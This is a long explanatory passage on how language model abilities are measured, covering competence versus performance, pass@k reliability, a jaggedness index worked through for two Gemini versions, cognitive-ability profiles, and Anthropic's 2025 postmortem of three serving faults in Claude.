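Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues published a proposed solution to both problems in 2017. On their account, a person can do X if there is some action available to her and she would normally do X if she tried to do that action. The dancer may succeed by trying to follow the music. Harding and Sharadin suggest that an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out. The account then correctly implies that a model that would never attempt hate speech lacks the ability to produce it.

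If a few minutes of extra training made this model produce hate speech, Harding and Sharadin would count that as evidence that it had the ability all along, even though its behaviour under every prompt suggests that it didn't. I think both verdicts need qualification, since the model lacks the ability when users can only write prompts but may have it when they can change the weights.

Another objection, which Harding and Sharadin trace to J. L. Austin, concerns external obstacles. In a common version, you have the general ability to break vases but can't break a particular vase while it is wrapped in thick bubble wrap. Similarly, a model behind a perfect content filter keeps its general ability to write hate speech, even though the product that includes the filter can't deliver any.

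### Whether a language model has a competence apart from its behaviour

All of this assumes that a model has an underlying competence that a test can miss. The linguist Roni Katzir rejected that assumption in 2023, writing that when models fail "it is their competence that is at fault" (quoted in Hu and Levy, 2023, *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*). People who lose track of a sentence can recover with more time, but he held that "further time and resources are of no use" to a language model.

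Hu and Levy take his reasoning to be that the weights and the preceding text completely determine the next-token probabilities, which the network always computes. It doesn't get tired or distracted, so nothing seems to prevent it from using what it has learned. The argument also guards against blaming every failure on the prompt, which would mean an evaluator never had to conclude that a model lacks a competence. Psychologists who attribute a person's failure to memory or attention can measure those separately.

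Hu and Levy argue that answering a question about a sentence is an additional task, beyond predicting its words. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model may correctly give "are" a higher probability than "is", yet answer wrongly when asked which word is more likely to come next. They propose treating the probabilities a model assigns to sentences as its competence, and its responses to prompts as its performance.

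In four experiments, they compared reading a model's probabilities directly with asking the model in words, using three phrasings for each task. They tested three of Google's Flan-T5 models, with 80 million to 3 billion weights, and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

| Task | Material | Direct measurement | Question in words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predict the last word | 384 simple factual sentences and 222 news items | Probability of the actual last word | Which word is most likely to come next? |
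| Choose between two words | 395 pairs, such as "The archer released the arrow" and "... the interview" | Which word has the higher probability | Which of these two words is more likely? |
| Judge a single sentence | 735 pairs that differ in one point of grammar | Which sentence has the higher probability | Is this a good English sentence? |
| Compare two sentences | The same 735 pairs | The same comparison | Which is the better English sentence? |

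Measuring the model's probabilities directly gave the best results in nearly all cases. Every model that scored above chance on grammar did better when the prompt presented both sentences together than when it presented them one at a time. In general, the less a question resembled next-word prediction, the less closely the answers matched the probabilities. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a question about grammar can't prove that the model lacks the grammar.

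Their small follow-up test in Mandarin complicates this, because GPT-3.5 compared sentences correctly about 60% of the time by the direct method and about 80% of the time when asked questions. Hu and Levy suggest that a model optimized for English may need more exposure to Chinese before it can assign sensible probabilities to Chinese sentences. Sentence probabilities can therefore also understate a model's knowledge. All six models are old, and Hu and Levy gave them no worked examples, so the size of the gap may not carry over to current models.

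Katzir's defenders can reasonably reply that an answer to a prompt also comes from next-token probabilities, which the same network computes from different preceding text. They can ask why "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" should count as competence when "1" after a question about two sentences counts only as performance. For grammar, the distinction makes sense because speaking a language and judging its sentences are different skills, and many fluent speakers are poor at judging. But judging sentences is part of the ability to teach grammar, and we can't learn whether a model can plan a holiday from the probability of any single sentence. Hu and Levy's proposal is a good rule for testing grammar, but I doubt it can define competence in general.

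In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, He, Nie and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier to tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones using the internal states of models with 7 to 8 billion weights. This method scored 97% on syntax, while the models scored 56.1% when asked in words, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers corrected for what the classifier could achieve on random numbers, but the classifier had still learned from labelled examples, unlike the models answering in words.

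Van Duijn and colleagues also point out a more basic problem, which is that a classifier may find information the model never uses. Changing the model's internal state and observing the effect on its output gives better evidence. They describe a small network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it, and when they edited that representation, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. In this case we can describe the information the network holds separately from its answers and show that it affects them. Such evidence is still rare, and most of it comes from small models and narrow tasks.

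Katzir's claim about time has held up worst. Millière and Rathkopf cite a 2025 study in which a model did better on hard mathematics and science questions when it could produce more reasoning before answering. They also describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal computation without writing anything down. In one example, someone was putting glow sticks into jars, and the model had to fill the gap in "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", and after more it favoured "glow sticks", although the weights and prompt were the same. Katzir could answer that the model lacks the competence with few repetitions and has it with more. But that standard would also imply that a person who needs pencil and paper for long multiplication lacks the competence to do it.

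### Excuses for people and not for models

When a person does badly on a test, psychologists routinely ask whether something other than the ability got in the way. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers seldom do this for language models, although they readily look for reasons to discount a model's successes. They suspect that researchers are trying, reasonably enough, not to see human qualities where there are none. They call the resulting mistake anthropocentric bias, which means judging models by human standards without justifying those standards. (A similar problem affects research on vision, where Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, found that human bias can distort how researchers interpret results.)

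One form of the bias is "auxiliary oversight", the assumption that a model that fails a test of some competence always lacks that competence. A model can also fail because the test requires something else as well, as Hu and Levy's grammar questions do and as a limit on answer length can. Or it may have too little computation available before it must answer, as in the glow-stick example.

A network can contain a correct method and still give wrong answers if another process inside it interferes. Researchers have studied this in small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. Some networks learned a general method but still held memorized answers to particular sums, which spoiled results on new sums until later training removed them.

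The other form, "mechanistic chauvinism", is to dismiss a model's success because the model doesn't work the way a person would. Millière and Rathkopf imagine a model that adds by a general method unlike ours. They argue that this model can add, whereas one that looks up memorized sums can't, because it has no way to handle a new sum. Some might object that humans are our only undisputed example of thought. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start from human abilities but deny that a model must share our methods.

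Their argument about failures is harder to apply, as a dispute over analogies shows. In 2023 Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched or beat the average person on puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" The answer is MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then used a shuffled alphabet, and the models did worse. They took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version required counting positions in the alphabet, which models at the time did badly without running code.

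Millière and Rathkopf call a demand auxiliary if it lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the ability in question. An experiment can check whether it lowers performance. For example, if giving the model a counting tool removes the errors, counting was the obstacle. But an experiment can't settle whether counting is separate from reasoning by analogy, because that depends on what we mean by the ability. Evaluators should decide this before they see the scores. Otherwise they could easily call a demand auxiliary just because a model they favour failed it.

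### Ability and reliability in numbers

A model that solves a problem on some attempts and not on others has shown some ability but little reliability. Suppose it solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails *k* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success, called pass@*k*, is:

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

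Suppose two models each get 60% on a test with ten tasks. Model A always solves six of the tasks and never solves the other four. Model B solves each task with probability 0.6. The table shows how many tasks we would expect each model to solve.

| Attempts at each task | A: at least once | B: at least once | A: every time | B: every time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 8.4 | 6 | 3.6 |
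| 5 | 6 | 9.9 | 6 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 6 | almost 10 | 6 | 0.06 |

Under these conditions, Model A can't do four of the tasks and is completely reliable at the other six, while Model B can do all ten but isn't reliable at any of them. Model B is far more useful if a program can check the answers and keep a correct one. If a user sees only one answer and can't check it, I would prefer Model A, because the user can at least learn which tasks to avoid.

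The formula must be applied to each task separately. Using Model A's average success rate of 0.6 gives 99% for five attempts, but the correct figure is 60%. It is also hard to establish that a model never solves a task. Ten failures in a row are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a success rate of up to 26%. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* that 256 failures in a row lower that limit to about 1.2%.

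High values of pass@*k* can be misleading too. Someone who guesses on a four-option question has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. The random program raised the same problem, which is why Harding and Sharadin's requirement that the model be trying still matters.

Kim and colleagues tested a small mathematics model from Alibaba, with 1.5 billion weights, on 500 problems before and after training that rewards correct answers. Its accuracy rose from 60.6% to 74.2%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts barely changed, from 97.2% to 97.0%. The training had mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Kim and colleagues call the share solved at least once "capability", although few users would say that a model can do something it gets right once in 256 attempts.

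Kim and colleagues explain the result by how the training works. If every attempt at a hard problem fails, the model learns nothing from that problem, and changes that help with easier problems may make it less likely to solve the hard one. The test results support the second claim only weakly. Of the 18 problems the original model solved between one and four times, three dropped to zero after training, but four improved. They report the same general pattern on the 7,500 training problems and in a model with 3 billion weights, and they caution that larger models or other subjects may behave differently.

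Giving a model more attempts doesn't help much if the conditions are causing the failures. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) gave 16 recent models everyday jobs in simulated apps, such as changing a user's password. The models completed 69.5% of the jobs on average. Lia and Dipta then added ordinary hazards, including a message from a friend asking for something the user didn't want and an error that didn't reveal whether an action had gone through. The jobs and the correct results stayed the same, but the average fell to 31.3%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 93% of the jobs in one attempt without the hazards, but only 44% with them, even counting the best of four attempts.

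## Measuring Gemini's unevenness against people

To tell whether a model's abilities are uneven, researchers need its results on several tasks and a pattern to compare them with. Karpathy compared models with people, in whom he thought different abilities go together. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, published in January 2026 by Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a way to calculate the difference. They express each of a model's scores in terms of how much people vary on the same task, then measure how widely the results spread. Their worked example uses two versions of Google's Gemini.

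### The jaggedness profile and index

The method starts with a set of tasks. For each task *i*, a researcher finds people's average score, μᵢ, and the standard deviation of their scores, σᵢ, which measures how far people typically fall from the average. If the model scores xᵢ, its normalized score is:

z′ᵢ = max(−C, min(C, (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ))

The fraction is a z-score, the number of standard deviations the model is above or below the average person. The rest of the formula clips the z-score, so anything above C becomes C and anything below −C becomes −C. Morris and colleagues use C = 3 as an example. Without a limit, a task that nobody can do would give an infinite z-score, because σ would be zero.

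The list of normalized scores is the model's jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of that list, where N is the number of tasks and z̄′ is the mean of the normalized scores:

J = √( (1/N) × Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² )

J ranges from 0 to C. It is 0 when the model is equally far above or below people on every task, so a model that is uniformly worse than people counts as perfectly smooth.

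The example uses two tests. AIME 2025 comes from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest scored out of 15. ARC-AGI-1 consists of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case.

| Model | Test | Model's score | People's average | Standard deviation | z-score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME 2025 | 13.20 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 1.99 |
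| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 41% | 64.2% | 22.8% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME 2025 | 14.25 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 75% | 64.2% | 22.8% | 0.47 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the AIME calculation is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99, and the ARC calculation is (41 − 64.2) / 22.8 = −1.02. Neither needs clipping. Their mean is 0.49, and each is about 1.50 away from it, so J = √((1.50² + 1.50²) / 2) = 1.50. For Gemini 3 Pro, the mean is 1.38, each score is about 0.91 away from it, and J is 0.91. (With only two tasks, J is always half the gap between them.)

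J therefore fell by about 0.60 from one version to the next. Both scores rose, but the ARC score rose much more, which narrowed the gap. Morris and colleagues say that in this simplified case Gemini's capabilities are becoming smoother. They use the figures to illustrate the method, without endorsing the two benchmarks, and leave measuring real models to later research.

### What two tests can show

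Some of the fall in J was almost inevitable, because both tests have a maximum score. A perfect 15 on AIME gives a z-score of 2.50, so Gemini 2.5 Pro could gain only another 0.51 there. It could gain 2.59 on ARC-AGI-1, where a perfect score gives 1.57. A model that answered everything correctly on both tests would have a J of 0.47. A model that answered everything wrongly would have a J of 0.52, making it less uneven than Gemini 3 Pro by this measure.

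The choice of tasks can also reverse the trend. Suppose the researchers had added a clock-reading test on which both versions of Gemini scored three standard deviations below people. J would then be 2.05 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.19 for Gemini 3 Pro, so the newer model would look more uneven. A real weakness that persisted while other abilities improved would have the same effect.

Another problem is that clipping can hide unevenness. With C = 3, z-scores of 4 and 9 both become 3, so a model with just those two scores would get a J of 0 instead of 2.5. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the ceiling is somewhat arbitrary. They suggest tying it to the 99th or 99.9th percentile of human performance, about 2.3 or 3.1 standard deviations, or replacing the z-scores with a method that uses medians, which outliers affect less. Tying C to a percentile would make it easier to interpret but would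 still hide differences among tasks on which a model far exceeds people.

### Choosing the people

Each z-score depends on which people took the test. The AIME is a contest for school students who scored highly in earlier competitions, according to Asia Maths Alliance, which gives contestants their results. Morris and colleagues call this group experts. The students are much better at competition mathematics than most adults, but they aren't professional mathematicians. The human figures for ARC-AGI-1 come from *H-ARC*, in which LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) tested 1,729 people on the benchmark's 400 training and 400 evaluation tasks. The example therefore compares Gemini with selected students in mathematics and with a more general group in visual reasoning.

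Suppose that adults in general would average 0.5 on AIME, with a standard deviation of 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers would not change, but its z-score would be 12.7, which clipping would reduce to 3. Its J would rise from 1.50 to 2.01, or to 6.86 without clipping.

Both baselines are valid. A school deciding how to set homework might compare a model with its pupils, while a company worried about hacking would compare it with security experts. But mixing different groups of people in one profile makes J hard to interpret, because part of the spread comes from differences between the groups.

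The conditions may differ too. Morris and colleagues compare a model with people working without tools, although both normally have access to calculators and search engines. UK Government BEIS's *AIME 2025*, a version of the contest for testing models, has 30 problems, so Gemini's 13.20 out of 15 is presumably a rescaled score of 88%. That isn't a whole number of problems on either scale, which suggests the score is an average over several attempts, whereas a student gets only one.

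Even saying that people can do a task may mean different things. In one test set of ARC-AGI-2, a successor to the puzzles in the example, nine or ten people attempted each task and an average of about 4.8 solved it. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates from this that the average person solved at most 53%. It adds that the technical report gives little information about the 407 participants or how the organizers recruited them.

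For the next version, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives a figure of 100%, which is the share of interactive environments that at least two people completed. All ten people who tried one environment completed it, but only six of the twelve who tried another did. The figure would still be 100% if exactly half of the people solved each environment, although the average person would solve 50%, so it can't be used as μ in the formula.

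It would also help to know how uneven individual people are. Morris and colleagues use a group average because no single person is equally good at everything. The group average has a z-score of 0 on every task, and so a J of 0, but most people in the group would have a higher J. If people's scores on the two tests were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, about 7% of people would have a J at least as high as Gemini 3 Pro's 0.91, and about 0.3% would reach Gemini 2.5 Pro's 1.50. The correlation is a guess, because the two human averages come from separate groups. If the same people took every test, researchers could work out how unusual a model's J would be for a person.

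### Unevenness without a defect

Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept", under which a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as people counts as smooth. They justify the human standard by pointing out that many concerns about safety and usability arise from differences between models and people, so the choice isn't in itself anthropocentric bias.

A low z-score doesn't by itself indicate a defect. A pocket calculator tested on equal numbers of arithmetic and conversation tasks could reach the highest possible J while working perfectly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-score of −1.02 on ARC-AGI-1 means it solved fewer puzzles than the average participant. An engineer would have to compare a deployment with others running the same weights to find out whether it was malfunctioning.

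A malfunction can even lower J. If a fault in the serving software cut Gemini 3 Pro's AIME score from 14.25 to 7.9 and left its ARC score unchanged, both z-scores would be 0.47, and J would drop from 0.91 to 0. The profile would show the damage as a sharp fall in one of its two values.

A model with more even abilities is not necessarily safer. Morris and colleagues suggest that a highly uneven system may need people to make up for its weaknesses, which could limit the harm it does on its own. Improving its weakest abilities may make it better at carrying out complex plans, including dangerous ones. They also suggest that uneven systems are more likely to complement workers than to replace them, and say that both ideas need research.

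### Profiles of cognitive abilities

In the example, AIME and ARC-AGI-1 represent two practical skills, mathematics and visual reasoning respectively. Morris and colleagues also consider profiles of what people use models for, which are useful to policymakers but lag behind events, and profiles of cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning.

A profile of practical skills is easy to use if the skills match the job. A company that wants a model to write software can look at its coding score. But there are many skills to choose from. Morris and colleagues mention one official list with 232 work activities and another with about 14,000 skills, and any shorter selection may be arbitrary. Cognitive frameworks usually have only ten to twenty main categories, but a good score for "memory" may not predict success in any real job, and categories drawn from human psychology may leave out abilities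 that people don't have.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, address the prediction problem by rating the questions before looking at the model's answers. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural sciences and understanding other people's minds. Ratings run from 0, for a question that doesn't need the ability, to "5+". GPT-4o applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with ratings agreed on by five people. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes the ratings as what a fully competent solver must have to answer correctly.

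To estimate an ability, Zhou and colleagues keep the questions on which no other demand is rated higher than the demand for that ability, plot the model's success rate at each level of that demand and fit a curve. The model's ability is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an estimated ability of 4.3 in natural sciences. It answered 62% of the selected questions correctly, but repeating the 699 hardest questions 500 times would lower that average to below 40%. The success rate at each level wouldn't change, so the estimated ability would still be 4.3.

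Such a profile can also suggest why a model fails. Zhou and colleagues imagine a system with four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, facing a question that demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. It will probably fail because its second ability is too low, even though its third is more than sufficient. A separate scale measures volume, or how long the task would take a competent person. If a model gets 95% of simple additions right and its errors are independent, it will get all ten right in a set of ten only about 60% of the time. A test that gives no credit unless all ten are correct makes the model look worse at arithmetic than it is.

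In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) adapted this approach to find out which jobs suit which models. They started with 18 abilities, dropped two because two AI raters couldn't agree on the demand levels, and merged the rest into eight groups. They then tested six systems from Google and OpenAI on 19,535 questions. The table gives averages for the six systems.

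| Ability | Accuracy on questions that need it | Estimated capability (log scale) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic memory, or general knowledge | 59.0% | 5.59 |
| Social cognition | 65.2% | 4.08 |
| Language | 58.8% | 4.02 |
| Information integration and control | 58.8% | 3.70 |
| Episodic memory | 56.0% | 3.23 |
| Action planning and simulation | 57.3% | 1.99 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 56.8% | 1.22 |
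| Object permanence | 45.8% | 0.29 |

The accuracies are mostly close together because nearly every question needs several abilities at once. All the questions need language, for example, so the accuracy for language is the accuracy on the whole test. A statistical model estimated the separate abilities from how success varied with the questions' demands. It was least able to separate the three weakest abilities from the others.

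All six profiles had similar shapes, with knowledge and language high and reasoning about objects and actions low. But Prunty and colleagues don't assume that a level 4 demand on one ability is as hard as one on another. If the scale for object permanence is stricter than the scale for general knowledge, all six systems will look weak at object permanence, so some of the shared shape may come from the scales. Comparing systems on the same ability avoids this problem. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 on action planning, while the next best system scored 2.37.

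Prunty and colleagues haven't yet tested people on these questions. The standard deviation of Gemini's eight averages is 1.62, but it isn't a J, because the scores aren't in human standard deviations. People might find object permanence much easier than general knowledge on the same scales, or they might have a profile like Gemini's.

To match the profiles to work, Prunty and colleagues asked employees which abilities mattered most for their main activities, and used answers from 410 of them. Planning, language and several kinds of memory mattered almost everywhere, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest suitability score of any system for all 18 activities. But the employees rated how important each ability was, not how much of it the work required. Language may be essential for answering customers' emails, for example, even if the emails are simple. Since the scores don't give a model's chance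 of success, Prunty and colleagues recommend them for deciding which uses to try first.

### Why one average can mislead a user

Users may find a model more or less uneven than its test results suggest, because their tasks differ from those in the tests. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), an economic analysis, represents possible tasks as points on a line. The model has the correct answer at some points and has to estimate the answers in between. For a task at distance *a* from the nearest known point on one side and *b* from the nearest on the other, the expected squared error is *ab*/(*a* + *b*). Halfway across a gap of length 2 it is 0.5, and halfway across a gap of length 8 it is 2. Gans does not explain what causes the gaps, which *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) investigates in a small artificial task.

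Gans compares this to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 20% of the walk on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A person who considers anything over 6 metres unsafe would be right to refuse to cross, although the plain average looks acceptable. Similarly, a benchmark with one question for each gap would understate users' average error, because their tasks fall into the long gaps more often. In Gans's main version, where the known points are scattered at random, users' average error is twice what such a benchmark would measure.

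Doubling the number of supports would shorten the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but people would still spend 80% of the walk on the longer ones. Similarly, a larger model may make fewer errors everywhere and still be just as uneven in relative terms. Reliable warnings about doubtful answers could make even a weak model useful, because users could rely on its other answers.

The result depends on users' tasks being spread evenly along the line. People may ask mostly about common subjects, which the training data cover well, and they would then do better than the benchmark suggests. In a retitled version of the paper, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Gans states more generally that an organization does worse than the benchmark when it mostly uses the system for the tasks the system handles worst.

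Suppose a model is 95% accurate at summarizing letters and 60% accurate at reading invoices. On a benchmark with 80% letters and 20% invoices, it scores 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88%. In an accounts office whose work is 30% letters and 70% invoices, the same model is 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 60 = 70.5% accurate. In an office whose work is 95% letters and 5% invoices, it is about 93% accurate.

The weights also affect which improvements look worthwhile. Raising accuracy on letters from 95% to 99% would add 3.2 points to the benchmark score but only 1.2 for the accounts office. Raising accuracy on invoices from 60% to 70% would add 2 points to the benchmark score and 7 for the office. A developer who wanted the best benchmark score would work on the letters.

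Gans recommends that developers report accuracy for each category of task, so that organizations can apply their own weights. J doesn't help with this, because it weights every task equally and doesn't show which ones are weak. A category's average can also hide unevenness within it. The 60% for invoices might be an average of 90% on typed ones and 30% on handwritten ones, if the test had equal numbers of each.

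## Faults in the system that served Claude in 2025

Any score for a model measures the deployment that answered the questions. In August and September 2025, some deployments of Claude answered noticeably worse than others. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published on 17 September, traced the decline to three separate faults in the serving software.

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers reach it through Anthropic's own service or through the cloud platforms Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Each kind of chip needs its own optimizations, so the same model can malfunction on one and work properly on another.

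### Three overlapping faults

| Fault | Began | Models | Ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Fix released 4 September, in place everywhere by 18 September |
| Improbable tokens became likely | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 28 August for the Opus models, 2 September for Sonnet 4 |
| The most probable token disappeared | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both) | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

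The routing fault sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for a context window of a million tokens. The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. From 5 August, the fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread work across its servers sent many more short requests to the servers being prepared for the longer window. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

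Routing was also "sticky", meaning that a server that had answered one message would probably answer the next. Some people therefore had problems throughout a conversation while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one misrouted message. Even without stickiness, a misrouting rate of 0.8% would give someone who sent 45 requests a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted.

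Anthropic doesn't explain why short requests got worse answers on these servers. One common way to lengthen a context window is to rescale the numbers that mark each token's position. This can reduce accuracy on short texts, but the company hasn't said whether it used this method.

The corrupted output came from a misconfiguration of the TPU servers on 25 August. A change meant to make them faster occasionally gave a high probability, wrongly, to tokens that hardly ever fit the context. The answer to a question in English might have the Thai greeting "สวัสดี" in the middle, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. This differs from ordinary sampling, which sometimes picks an unlikely token even when the probabilities are correct.

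Anthropic published the share of requests affected only for the routing fault, so nobody outside the company can say which of the three faults did the most damage.

### How the software lost the most probable token

Anthropic's software discards unlikely tokens before it picks one. It keeps the most probable tokens, enough for their probabilities to add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. Claude is too large for a single chip, so the probabilities are spread over tens of chips, which have to exchange data to rank them.

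In December 2024 engineers noticed that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most probable token at "temperature zero", the setting at which the software should always choose that token. This was a rounding error that arose because the network computed probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler saved time by carrying out some steps in a more precise 32-bit format. In a simplified example, one step computes the highest probability as 0.4010, while another stores it as 0.4004, the nearest value that the 16-bit format allows. If the software then keeps only tokens with a probability of at least 0.4010, it drops the most probable one. The engineers added a workaround.

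In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers rewrote the sampling code to fix the rounding properly and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a different fault, in an operation called approximate top-*k*.

An exact top-*k* operation finds the *k* most probable tokens in the vocabulary, which used to be slow on TPUs. The usual approximate method splits the vocabulary into groups, keeps the most probable token from each group and ranks only those. Take 47 × 86 again, where the network gave the correct third digit, 4, a probability of 0.7 and the wrong digit, 3, a probability of 0.2. Suppose that 5 has 0.06 and 2 has 0.04, and that the software needs the top two. If 4 and 3 are in one group and 5 and 2 in the other, the method returns 4 and 5 and misses the 3. This rarely happens when there are far more groups than tokens needed, because the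 leading candidates usually fall in different groups. The method should never miss the 4, because no other token is more probable.

The compiler fault broke that guarantee. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), the operation returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. In the example, the network still computes the same probabilities, but if the 4 is dropped, only 0.2, 0.06 and 0.04 remain, so the software picks 3 two times out of three and never picks the correct digit.

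Whether the fault appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether engineers had debugging tools switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. While investigating, Anthropic found that exact top-*k* was no longer so slow, and switched to it.

### Why the search took weeks

The complaints that began in early August looked at first like those any popular product gets. Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, prompted by the number and persistence of the complaints.

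Anthropic's tests didn't help much. Suppose Sonnet 4 answered 80% of a set of questions correctly on the right server and 60% on the wrong one. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the average would fall by 0.16 percentage points. Chance alone typically moves the score on a 1,000-question test by about 1.3 points, so the drop would be too small to detect. Even in the worst hour, the average would have fallen by only 3.2 points. These accuracies are invented because Anthropic hasn't published the real ones, but averaging always dilutes the effect of a fault confined to a few servers.

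Anthropic adds that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that grades only the final answer may miss the damage. The company's privacy rules also slowed the search, because they limit engineers' access to conversations that users haven't reported. Anthropic has promised to run its tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, to catch errors like the misrouting.

The three faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints contradicted each other. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected the rise with that day's routine change in load balancing.

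Anthropic's public notices show how its diagnosis developed. In one that Willison quoted, the company attributed 56.5 hours of lower quality in Opus 4.1, ending early on 28 August, to an update to its serving software. It had reversed the update for that model and was reversing it for Opus 4. The dates and models match those of the corrupted output, which continued on Sonnet 4 for five more days. On 9 September, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident log, listed two faults as resolved and reported that the company was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1. Three days later, Anthropic added Opus 3 to the affected models.

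### Whether Claude malfunctioned

Whether these deployments were dysfunctional in Floridi and colleagues' sense depends on what users could justifiably expect of them. Anthropic's own standard is that users should get the same quality whichever platform handles their request, and the affected deployments fell short of it.

Whether a server counts as defective still depends on what it is compared with. If all the TPU servers running Haiku 3.5 had the same compiler fault, they were defective compared with Haiku 3.5 on other chips, or with themselves a week earlier, but not compared with each other. The evidence about the misrouted requests is also incomplete, because Anthropic implies but never states that the long-context servers held exactly the same weights as the ordinary ones. If they didn't, the case would resemble the Knight Capital server that ran a different version of the program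 from the others.

On the stricter view that software can't malfunction, every fault is in somebody's design. The people who wrote the routing rules are then responsible for the misrouting, whoever misconfigured the servers for the Thai greeting, and the compiler's developers for the missing token. But it can be hard to tell whose design is at fault. Anthropic first treated the rounding problem of December 2024 as a bug, then found that the compiler was working as intended, because a setting that allows extra precision is on by default. The error was therefore in sampling code written on the assumption that there would be no extra precision.

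The strict verdict is useful to someone assessing the weights, who should discard results from the faulty servers and test again. It is less useful to customers, who can buy Claude's answers but not its weights. Willison called the Opus episode a "genuine model degradation", which is a fair description for a customer, although an update to the serving software had caused it. Under either verdict, users shouldn't conclude from those answers that Claude lacked the ability.

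But a user who sees only the answer rarely knows that this advice applies. A Thai word in an English sentence strongly suggests a server fault, but a wrong digit looks the same whether the network or the sampling software produced it. With the invented accuracies above, a wrong answer from Sonnet 4 would have had a 1.6% chance of coming from a misrouted request when 0.8% of requests were misrouted. In the worst hour the chance would have been about 28%, so most wrong answers would still have come from correctly routed requests. Asking again in the same conversation was a poor check, since sticky routing would probably send the question back to the same server.

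### Evidence that identifies a serving fault

The best evidence comes from comparing the system with a reference deployment that runs the same weights with the same settings and is known to work. If engineers in the example above had tested the wrong servers separately, they would have been looking for a difference of 20 points instead of 0.16, and a hundred questions on each kind of server would probably have been enough to detect it.

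Anthropic had reference points for comparison. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock, against 16% on Anthropic's own service, and the other two faults never reached the outside platforms. For the compiler fault, engineers wrote a short piece of code that gave wrong results on TPUs and correct results on ordinary processors. This test is especially good evidence because it involves no language model, so there is no dispute about what counts as a good answer.

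The date of a change is weaker evidence, because large services change all the time. Anthropic altered its systems on 25, 26 and 29 August, so any one of these changes, or several together, could have caused a rise in complaints at the end of the month.

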